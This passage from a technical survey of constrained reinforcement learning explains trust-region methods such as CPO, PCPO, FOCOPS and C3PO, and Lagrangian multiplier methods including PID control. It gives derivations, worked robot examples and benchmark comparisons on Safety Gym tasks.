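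RAPCPO uses the estimate to split the states into two groups. The critic changes the gradient in both groups, but RAPCPO doesn't filter actions. Where the estimate is below p, the update follows only the gradient that raises the chance of safe arrival. Where the estimate is at least p, the update combines that gradient with one that reduces effort. If the two conflict, the update removes from each the part that opposes the other. With equal training, RAPCPO reached the target in 78 per cent of runs with the point robot and 89 per cent with the aircraft, compared with 62 and 74 per cent for RC-PPO, an earlier reachability method for deterministic worlds. It also used less effort than RESPO on a pendulum task.

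All these runs set p to 0.5. The policies achieved much higher arrival rates because the combined updates keep raising the chance of arrival after it passes p. In practice, p is more a tuning parameter than an indication of how often the robot will succeed. With 10 per cent noise in its actions, the hopper hardly moved at p = 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high arrival rates for moderate effort, and from 0.8 upwards the effort rose sharply for very few additional arrivals.

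## Cost advantages inside a trust region, from 2017

An algorithm can measure a policy's cost only by running the policy, and a robot may hit something during that run. To keep every policy within a cost limit during training, the algorithm therefore has to predict a new policy's cost from data collected with the old one. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), published by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, uses the cost advantage to make this prediction.

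### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not run

Let π be the old policy, with its value function V_C and its cost advantage A_C, and let π′ be the new policy. Suppose π′ runs for an episode. At each step, the surprise from GAE is

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

and its average over the possible next states is A_C(s_t, a_t). Now multiply these surprises by 1, γ, γ² and so on, and add them up. Every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to the total cost of the episode minus V_C(s₀). Over many episodes, the total cost averages J_C(π′) and V_C(s₀) averages J_C(π), because both policies start from the same states. This proves the performance difference lemma for cost:

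J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s and a drawn from π′

The factor in front is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², …, which turns an average per step into a total.

The algorithm can account for the new policy's actions by reweighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For the states, CPO makes the same substitution as TRPO and uses those that the old policy visited:

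L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s drawn from π and a from π′

When the two policies are identical, this forecast matches the true cost in value and gradient. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent variant of CPO, also relies on this property.

Larger policy changes can make the forecast inaccurate. Suppose the old policy enters a narrow corridor in 1 episode out of 100, while the new one enters it in 10 out of 100 and also drives less carefully inside, which adds 2 units of cost per visit. The forecast includes the cost of entering more often, but it uses the old rate of visits to calculate the cost of careless driving, so it adds 0.02 units per episode instead of 0.2.

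### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error:

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε/(1−γ)² · E[ D_TV ]

D_TV is half the total change in action probabilities in a state, averaged over the states the old policy visited. ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound follows because the frequencies with which the two policies visit states differ by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times D_TV, and each unit of difference changes the total cost by at most ε/(1−γ).

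A trust region that holds the average KL divergence to δ also holds the average D_TV to √(δ/2). If the update keeps the forecast within the limit d, the true cost therefore satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.141 × 0.99 × 10,000 × ε, or about 1,400ε. If costs are at most 1 per step, the discounted total is at most 100, so the bound for a limit of 25 is uninformative once ε reaches 0.054.

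The performance difference lemma gives a better bound without any trust region. No state contributes more than ε to the lemma's average over states, so a new policy's cost exceeds the old one's by at most ε/(1−γ), however far apart the policies are. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 100ε, and the trust region gives a tighter bound only when δ is below about 0.00005. That is 200 times smaller than the δ = 0.01 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments. They also used γ = 0.995, for which their bound is about 5,600ε and the lemma's is 200ε.

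At practical settings, the guarantee doesn't usefully bound the violation, but it does show how the error changes with the size of the update. Cost advantages average to zero under the old policy, so ε also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. Halving a small change in the policy therefore cuts the worst-case error to roughly a quarter, but only halves the expected improvement. The overshoot is measured from d rather than from the previous policy's cost, so violations don't accumulate across updates as long as each update can bring the forecast within the limit. These results assume exact cost advantages, but the algorithm has only a critic's estimates.

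### CPO's update and its recovery step

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that provably never lowers return or breaks the limit. It subtracts a penalty for changing the policy from the objective and adds another to the forecast cost. With γ close to 1, these penalties are so steep that the policy would hardly move. CPO replaces them with a trust region:

maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]
subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d
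and average KL divergence ≤ δ

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, which makes this problem too expensive to solve exactly. For small steps, the reward objective and the forecast cost are nearly linear in the parameters, and the KL divergence is nearly quadratic. Write Δ for the change in the parameters, g for the gradient of the reward objective, b for the gradient of the forecast cost, H for the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and x = J_C(π) − d for the excess over the limit. The approximate problem is

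maximise g·Δ subject to x + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ

and its solution has the form

Δ = η H⁻¹(g − λb)

where η sets the length of the step. This is a step along a mixed advantage, but with a λ that CPO calculates afresh at every update. With a single cost, a formula gives both λ and η. Inverting H directly would be too slow, so CPO uses an iterative approximation, the conjugate gradient method. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both constraints. The linear part of the approximation seems to be sound, since *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that a similar method predicted cost improvements accurately on its own samples.

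In the three-action robot example, if the cost limit equals the current cost of 2, CPO's λ is again 2.14. A step within a trust region of 0.01 then raises the return from 6 to 6.20 and lowers the cost to 1.99.

If the policy is over its limit, CPO first checks whether one step can bring the forecast back. For this robot, a trust region of 0.01 can lower the forecast cost by at most 0.31. With an excess below 0.31, CPO still uses the reward advantage to choose among the steps that restore the limit. With a larger excess, no permitted step is enough and CPO takes the recovery step:

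Δ = −√( 2δ / (b·H⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b

This step omits the reward gradient g, so it depends only on the cost. Achiam and colleagues justify its direction as a limiting case, since the ordinary update approaches this one as the overlap between the trust region and the permitted policies shrinks to a point. If the robot's cost limit drops to 1, a recovery step lowers the cost from 2 to 1.71 and the return from 6 to 5.37. Reaching the limit takes several such steps, and in some tasks they can keep the policy away from the best safe behaviour.

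### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In the circle task, a robot earns reward for running along a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In the gather task, each apple gives a reward of 10 and each bomb incurs a cost of 1. A point robot and a four-legged ant did both tasks, and a humanoid did only the circle task. The cost limits were tight, at 10 per 1,000-step episode for the humanoid and 0.1 bombs per episode for the point robot on a map with two apples and eight bombs. The point robot's results are averaged over five random seeds and the others over ten.

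In all five combinations, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limit in all of them. The main competing method used the same kind of trust-region step but learned its Lagrange multiplier gradually. It usually ended within the limit but was often too strict or too lax before then. On the ant's circle task, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations by the point robot but substantially reduced its return.

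CPO does not require choosing a fixed penalty weight, and results with fixed penalties were very sensitive to that choice. On the circle task with the ant, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

These results depended on a safety margin. In every task except the point robot's gather task, CPO constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The main learning curves show this enlarged cost, not the real one. In a separate comparison on the real cost, the margin almost fully offset CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO slightly exceeded the limit.

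The cost advantage also needed its own GAE decay parameter. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for cost and 0.95 for reward. With κ = 1 for cost, they greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and CPO took unsafe steps, presumably because each step reduced cost by less than predicted.

### Projecting back to the permitted policies

A recovery step makes no progress on the task. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) keep the reward advantage in every update by splitting the update into two steps. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores cost, then moves to the nearest policy whose forecast cost is within the limit. PCPO can measure distance by KL divergence or by the Euclidean distance between parameters.

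The table applies CPO and the KL version of PCPO to the three-action robot, with a trust region of 0.01.

| Cost limit | Method | Fast | Slowly | Still | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before the update | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | CPO | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 6.20 | 1.99 |
| 2 | PCPO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 6.07 | 2.00 |
| 1 | CPO (recovery step) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 5.37 | 1.71 |
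| 1 | PCPO | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 4.29 | 1.19 |

At the limit, PCPO moves in the same direction as CPO but only a third as far, because the projection undoes most of the reward step. Well above the limit, PCPO takes the larger step, because its projection doesn't have to stay in the trust region and goes in one jump to where the linear forecast puts the limit. In the last row, the jump is about ten times the permitted KL divergence, and the forecast misses by 0.19. Yang and colleagues' worst-case bound reflects this, since it grows with the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit.

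"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" compares PCPO with CPO on the circle and gather tasks and on two traffic problems, one with traffic lights and one with a fleet of autonomous vehicles at a bottleneck. On average, PCPO earned about 15 per cent more reward and had 3.5 times fewer violations. On the point robot's circle task, the paper reports 66 times less violation for the same improvement in reward. However, all methods ran with a trust region δ of 0.0001. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to √δ, so the step is a tenth as long as it would be with a trust region of 0.01. This setting doesn't affect PCPO's projection, so it may explain some of the difference in violations.

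Projecting by plain parameter distance kept the cost within the limit more reliably, but the reward fluctuated. Projecting by KL divergence gave steadier improvement.

### Solving for the policy before fitting the network

CPO and PCPO both need the matrix H. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid it by solving CPO's problem for the action probabilities first and for the network afterwards. If the policy could take any probabilities in any state, and the old policy is within its limit, the best update would be

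π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ )

where τ is a temperature that controls how far the policy moves. The update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its mixed advantage. For the three-action robot at its limit, λ = 2.14 and τ = 11.3 give exactly CPO's row in the table, because that robot's policy can take any three probabilities. A neural network can't set the probabilities in each state independently. The algorithm, FOCOPS, therefore trains the network towards π* by ordinary gradient descent and ignores samples from states where the policy has already moved too far.

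This removes the errors from linearising the problem and approximating the inverse of H, but sampling error remains. Calculating the right λ and τ would require a sum or integral over all actions in every state, which is impractical, so FOCOPS keeps τ fixed and adjusts λ after each batch according to the constraint violation. This is simpler, but it loses a feature that distinguishes CPO from multiplier methods, which is that CPO solves for a new λ at each update.

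Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six walking and swimming robots with a speed limit and on two circle tasks, with ten seeds each. It achieved higher reward than CPO on all eight, from 10 per cent more on half-cheetah (1,612 against 1,471) to about two and a half times as much on the ant's circle task (966 against 391). CPO's average cost never exceeded the limit, but on the humanoid it was a fifth below it. FOCOPS's average cost was closer to the limit and exceeded it on half-cheetah and the swimmer, by at most 3 per cent. Changing the fixed temperature lowered FOCOPS's performance by an average of 7.4 per cent.

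### Approaching the limit slowly

All three methods let a policy go straight to its cost limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that with neural networks the boundary between permitted and forbidden policies is curved, and that a policy that reaches it too soon may settle where it satisfies the limit but earns little reward. They propose following the central path, a route from optimisation theory that stays inside the permitted region and approaches the boundary gradually.

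An earlier algorithm by the same three researchers, C-TRPO, does this by changing the trust region. Let B = d − J_C(π) be the unused part of the budget, and let y be the share of B that would remain after an update according to the forecast. C-TRPO adds a multiple of

y − log y − 1

to the KL divergence. This term is zero when the forecast cost doesn't change and infinite when the update would use up the budget, so the trust region contains only policies with a forecast within the limit. Outside the limit the term is undefined, and C-TRPO has to take recovery steps until the policy is safe again.

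Central Path PPO, or C3PO, approximates the same path with an addition to the PPO loss:

penalty = weight × max{ 0, forecast rise in cost − 0.05B }

An update can use 5 per cent of the remaining budget without penalty. If every update does so, about half of the original budget is left after 14 updates. When the policy is over its limit, the remaining budget is negative and the allowance equals all of it, so the penalty lasts until the forecast is back at the limit. The reward advantage stays in the loss, and there is no separate recovery step. C3PO therefore permits unsafe policies during training. It is meant to produce a safe final policy, for example after training in a simulator, whereas CPO was meant to keep every policy during training close to the limit.

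Milosevic and colleagues compared the methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Each cell shows return, then cost.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,106 / 25.1 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 2,458 / 13.3 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 2,824 / 23.1 |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,569 / 16.2 |
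| Hopper velocity | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,696 / 25.7 |
| Racecar circle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 29.8 / 23.1 |
| Point push | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 28.9 |
| Point goal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 |
| Car button | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 1.1 / 33.5 |

C3PO's cost is far below the limit on most of the first six tasks, but among these it earns more than CPO only on point push. On the humanoid, its cost is 1.2 against a limit of 25, and it earns less than both other methods. On the last two tasks it earns more, but its cost is well over the limit. The case for approaching the limit slowly is therefore weaker than the argument suggests, because C3PO left much of the budget unused on the easier tasks and still exceeded it on the harder ones. C-TRPO, which needs more computation, came closer to the intended result, with costs at or below about 25 on seven of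 the eight tasks.

### How the methods compare in 2026

By 2026, CPO was a standard baseline for newer algorithms. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as more mathematically structured than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier but more complex to implement. On several tasks, the simpler multiplier methods earn more reward. Belouadah and colleagues reran the trust-region methods in 2026 to compare them with their own algorithm, using a cost limit of 25 and five seeds.

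| Method | Humanoid velocity: return | Cost | Point goal: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,213 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| PCPO | 4,706 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| FOCOPS | 5,296 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| C-TRPO | 5,451 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 24.8 |

The advantages that PCPO and FOCOPS had over CPO in 2020 don't reappear here. PCPO earned less reward than CPO on both tasks and on the ant (1,729 against 3,056), which fits its shorter steps near the limit. FOCOPS earned less reward than CPO on both tasks and had a higher cost. Results for competing methods, including those from 2020, depend on how carefully the experimenters tune them.

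CPO exceeded the cost limit on the point robot's goal task in both recent comparisons, and it reached a cost of about 33 with the car on the button task. A poor cost critic could cause such violations even if the update were exact. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore keeps CPO's update and changes only the cost advantage, correcting it upwards near unsafe states stored in a memory. Here the trust region also keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for those stored states to remain relevant.

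## Weighting cost advantages against reward advantages, from 2018

CPO recalculates the weight on cost at every update, using a prediction of the new policy's cost. The Lagrangian method instead carries this weight, λ, from one update to the next and adjusts it according to the cost the policy actually incurs. It is one of the most widely used ways to train under a cost limit because it needs no second-order optimization and works with almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The version built on PPO is called PPO-Lagrangian.

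### The objective and its two steps

The method turns the constrained problem into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

The goal of training is to find the policy that maximises L when λ is set to minimise it. If a policy is over its limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If a policy is within its limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return within the limit.

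In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. After running the policy and estimating both advantages, it takes an ordinary PPO or TRPO step with the mixed advantage in place of the reward advantage. The limit d plays no part in this step because it doesn't depend on the policy. Many implementations use

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the update from growing with λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5. At λ = 9, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost has a weight of 0.9. As λ rises further, the update approaches a step based only on cost.

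The multiplier step then compares the measured cost with the limit:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) }

where η is a step size. With a limit of 25, η = 0.02 and λ starting at 0, four batches might go as follows.

| Batch | Measured cost | Excess over limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | +0.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

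λ stays high after the policy meets the limit. At a steady cost of 20, it would take eleven more updates to return to zero. This memory is useful, because the policy may be safe only as long as cost carries some weight. But it also causes a delay in both directions. λ is too small when violations begin and can be too large after they end, so the cost may swing back and forth across the limit. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a widely used software library, attributes the large oscillations of PPO-Lagrangian to the difficulty of choosing the starting value and learning rate of λ. Another library, described in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, updates λ once per epoch with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The size of the excess then matters less than in the table.

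Larger steps would not fix the delay. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the λ that minimises it is either 0 or the largest value allowed. An algorithm that solved for this λ exactly each time would switch between ignoring cost and focusing almost entirely on reducing it.

The three-action robot shows another reason for oscillation. Its best policy within a limit of 2 mixes going fast with going slowly, but these two actions tie only at λ = 1.5. Each time λ crosses 1.5, the updates change direction and move the policy away from this mixture.

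### One critic or two

For a fixed λ, a second critic is mathematically unnecessary. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step:

r′ = r − λc

The expected total of r′ is the expected total of r minus λ times the expected total of c. This holds from any state and after any action, so V′ = V_R − λV_C and Q′ = Q_R − λQ_C. Subtracting one from the other gives

A′ = A_R − λA_C

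which is the mixed advantage. With λ = 2, the robot's penalised returns are 12 − 10 = 2 for going fast, 6 − 2 = 4 for going slowly and 0 for standing still. Their average is 2, so the advantages are 0, +2 and −2, the same as those from two separate critics.

The equivalence requires exact critics, the same discount factor for reward and cost, and a cost that is summed over steps. GAE estimates also match if both use the same decay κ, because each one-step temporal-difference error splits in the same way. The equivalence does not hold for a critic that estimates the worst violation along a path or the average over the worst episodes, because a penalty added at each step cannot reproduce those quantities.

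In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor use the one-critic version. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains its critic on the penalised reward and updates λ from the measured constraint. The per-step penalty is only a guide and can differ from the constraint. They prove that RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that λ changes more slowly than the policy and the critic, and that minimising the penalty leads to permitted policies. A robot with a limit on motor torque can meet the second condition because applying no torque satisfies the limit, but the theorem doesn't rule out that useless policy. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) still recommends RCPO for saving energy while keeping accumulated climate violations near a limit.

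Separate reward and cost critics help mainly because λ changes during training. For example, a state with an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 6 has a combined value of 5.8 at λ = 0.7 and 2.8 at λ = 1.2. When λ rises from 0.7 to 1.2, a single critic keeps predicting about 5.8 until it learns from new data, whereas two critics give the new value immediately.

Reward and cost can also have very different scales. In the velocity tasks, for example, returns are in the thousands and costs are in the tens. With two critics, each can have its own scaling and κ. An engineer can also read and check a cost critic's forecast, whereas a combined value of 5.8 could come from a slow, harmless policy or a fast, dangerous one.

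Off-policy methods, which reuse data from older policies, usually keep two critics as well. *SGPC* (2026) gives the standard policy loss as −Q_R + λQ_C. These methods can use Q directly because it differs from the advantage only by V, which doesn't depend on the action.

### What normalisation does to the weight

PPO implementations often rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the algorithm mixes first and normalises afterwards, the balance between reward and cost stays at λ and only the overall size of the update changes. If it normalises each advantage first, it is using

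A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C

where σ_R and σ_C are the two standard deviations. Apart from the overall size and the subtraction of the means, this is a mixed advantage with an effective weight of λσ_R/σ_C.

For the robot, σ_R is 4.90 and σ_C is 2.16, so λ = 1 acts like a weight of 2.27. Increasing the weight from 1 to 2.27 changes the favoured action from going fast to going slowly.

The ratio also changes during training. As a policy becomes safer, its cost advantages tend to shrink, and dividing by a smaller σ_C raises the effective weight even if λ stays fixed. If σ_C fell to a tenth of its value, λ = 1 would give an effective weight of 22.7. In a batch with almost no costs, the division also magnifies errors in the cost critic. An adaptive λ can compensate for a constant ratio, but it no longer equals the number of units of return that offset one unit of cost.

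*SafeDojo* (2026) nevertheless argues for normalising reward and cost separately. It trains robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions, and it scores each attempt against others in a group instead of using a critic. It argues that normalising a combined score blurs the relative structure of reward and cost, whereas separate normalisation preserves that structure until λ combines the two. Separate normalisation makes λ less sensitive to units, but the conversion factor between reward and cost then varies between batches.

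### The Safety Gym comparison

CPO performed better than a multiplier method in its original 2017 experiments. Ray, Achiam and Amodei found the opposite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode and three random seeds per task. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. "Excess cost" is the final cost above the limit, and "cost during training" covers the whole run.

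| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but reduced the return by between two thirds and three quarters. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that exceeds its cost limit below every policy that meets it, so CPO did poorly by their rule. Someone willing to accept some violations could rank the methods differently.

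Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the 2017 tasks. A multiplier could plausibly handle such errors better. If the cost estimates are consistently too low, the measured cost stays above the limit and the multiplier, λ, keeps rising until it compensates. CPO doesn't carry a correction like this from one calculation to the next, so it can repeat the same error. However, Ray and colleagues also left out the learned safety margin that had kept CPO within its limit in 2017. They tuned every method by hand and warn that the results don't show each method's best performance.

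Returns varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 57 per cent of PPO's return. With the four-legged Doggo, it achieved 5 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian achieved none, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. Both Lagrangian policies were close to the cost limit but had hardly learned the task.

### Faster multipliers

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that adjusts heating to reach a set temperature. The standard update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. They add a proportional term, which responds to the present excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost. The complete rule is known as PID control:

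λ = max{ 0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost }

Each of the three constants K sets the strength of one term. The accumulated excess cannot fall below zero, and the derivative term is zero when the cost falls. The comparison of the two rules below sets all three constants to 0.02 and includes a fifth batch in which the cost jumps to 40.

| Batch | Measured cost | λ, standard update | λ, PID |
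|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

PID control raises λ sooner at the start, lowers it sooner as the cost falls, and reacts more strongly to the jump. The derivative term can raise λ even before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that PID control performs better than earlier methods on Safety Gym and is less sensitive to settings. They also rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, so the two have equal influence at λ = 1, whatever their units.

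In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop the running multiplier and derive the weight from the unused budget:

weight = 1 / (τ × unused budget), up to a maximum of τ

With τ = 2, the weight is 0.05 when 10 units of budget remain, 0.5 when 1 unit remains, and 2 when a quarter of a unit or less remains, so the penalty begins before any violation. Near the limit, the method also adds a small bonus to encourage the policy to explore actions that strongly affect cost, but only when the update reduces cost.

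The paper criticizes Lagrangian methods for imposing no penalty while a policy is within its limit. This is true only before the first violation. Afterwards, a penalty can remain even when the policy is back within its limit, as with λ = 1.1 at a cost of 20. The new rule's weight never exceeds τ, so a policy can remain over the limit if the task needs a heavier penalty.

The method is abbreviated PCPO, as is the projection method from 2020. It stayed within the cost limit on four velocity tasks, with six seeds each, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on three of them. Each table cell shows return, then cost.

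| Task | Cost limit | Preemptive penalty | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342 / 240 | 1,307 / 260 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,573 / 313 | 2,786 / 296 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752 / 448 | 3,444 / 467 |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 3,747 / 432 | 3,303 / 515 |

Return was 3 to 28 per cent higher, and cost varied much less between runs. But each cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained policy, so the results don't show how the method performs under strict limits such as 25.

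CSPO, the 2026 algorithm by Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary weight while the policy is over its limit:

effective weight = λ + α × excess / (steepness of the cost)²

The steepness is the length of the cost gradient, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the extra weight is meant to remove. Suppose λ is 0.7, the excess is 20 and α is 0.3. The effective weight is then 1.0 if the squared steepness is 20, and 1.9 if it is 5. A lower steepness requires a larger weight because cost responds less to each change in the policy. The extra weight falls to zero when cost reaches the limit, so it doesn't leave the policy overly cautious.

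CSPO was the only one of these three methods to stay within the cost limit of 25 on all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks tested. Each cell shows return, then cost.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
| Humanoid velocity | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 |
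| Hopper velocity | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| Point goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
| Point button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 |

CSPO's return is 1 to 3 per cent higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on the ant and the humanoid, and about 10 per cent higher on the two point-robot tasks. Setting α to zero turns CSPO into PPO-Lagrangian, so the comparison isolates the effect of the correction fairly well. On half-cheetah, PID control and several other methods achieved higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues propose an automatic rule that ties α to the size of the violation, but they used 0.85 for the velocity tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks.

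The newest of these rules addresses the problem that the exact minimiser jumps between extremes. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) make the multiplier's objective nonlinear, then search for the best λ directly. Their method met the limit on average cost in all six settings they tested from HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act on images. In several, it had a higher reward and a lower cost than the human baseline.

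### Return and cost across fixed multipliers

Knowing what each fixed λ achieves helps in judging an update rule. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using ten seeds for each. They rescaled the cost gradient as Stooke and colleagues had done, so λ = 1 gives cost and reward equal influence on every task.

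Return and cost both fall as λ rises, except over small ranges of λ on two tasks. The λ that meets a given limit differs greatly between tasks, and results for the same λ vary widely between seeds. The return lost per unit of cost removed also changes along each curve of return against cost. On the point robot's circle task, return drops steeply once the permitted cost falls below about 20, but raising the limit above that adds little return. On the button task, the curve is close to a straight line. The hopper's curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that.

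Spoor and colleagues then trained with the standard multiplier update at two limits per task. Each result shows return, then cost.

| Task | Limits | Stricter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.8 / 19.9 |
| Point goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.8 / 25.5 |
| Point button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 5.6 / 26.7 |
| Walker velocity | 25 and 400 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,400 / 381.7 |

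Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 removed 71 per cent of the return on the goal task and none on the circle task. For the walker, a limit 16 times as high raised the return by only 9 per cent. A single benchmark result at a limit of 25 is therefore weak evidence of how much safety reduces return in general.

Across 16 combinations of task and limit, the standard update exceeded the limit in four, always by less than 3 units. PID control and a fixed λ chosen from the curves each exceeded it in seven. On the ant task with a limit of 25, the fixed λ gave an average return of −2,602, with very large variation between seeds. Knowing a good λ in advance therefore does not replace feedback during training.

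The PID result needs some caution. Spoor and colleagues switched off the derivative term and set the other two constants to 0.0001, so a cost 20 above the limit adds only 0.002 to the integral part of λ at each update. On the goal task with a limit of 25, their version reached a return of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8, while Belouadah and colleagues' version reached a return of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. Such a large gap between two implementations of the same method suggests that the controller's settings can matter more than the choice of rule.

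### One multiplier for many states or agents

A single λ responds to the average cost, so a policy can meet its limit while remaining dangerous in particular states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own λ, as RCRL does. But the network's outputs for different states are linked, so a correction in one state can shift λ in others. According to the paper, this amplifies the oscillations of the ordinary method.

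A similar problem arises when several robots share one cost. Suppose three robots carry a load that is about to hit an obstacle, and only one can steer it away. If all three receive the same penalty, the other two may stop pushing towards the goal, and the team gets stuck. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, which it calculates by differentiating through a simulator of the whole episode.

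If the worst violation so far grows by 0.3 and the robots' shares of influence are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, their costs are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. Their average is still 0.3, the team's cost. Each robot learns from the shared reward advantage minus λ times its own cost advantage. The multiplier λ still depends on the undivided cost, because the limit applies to the team.

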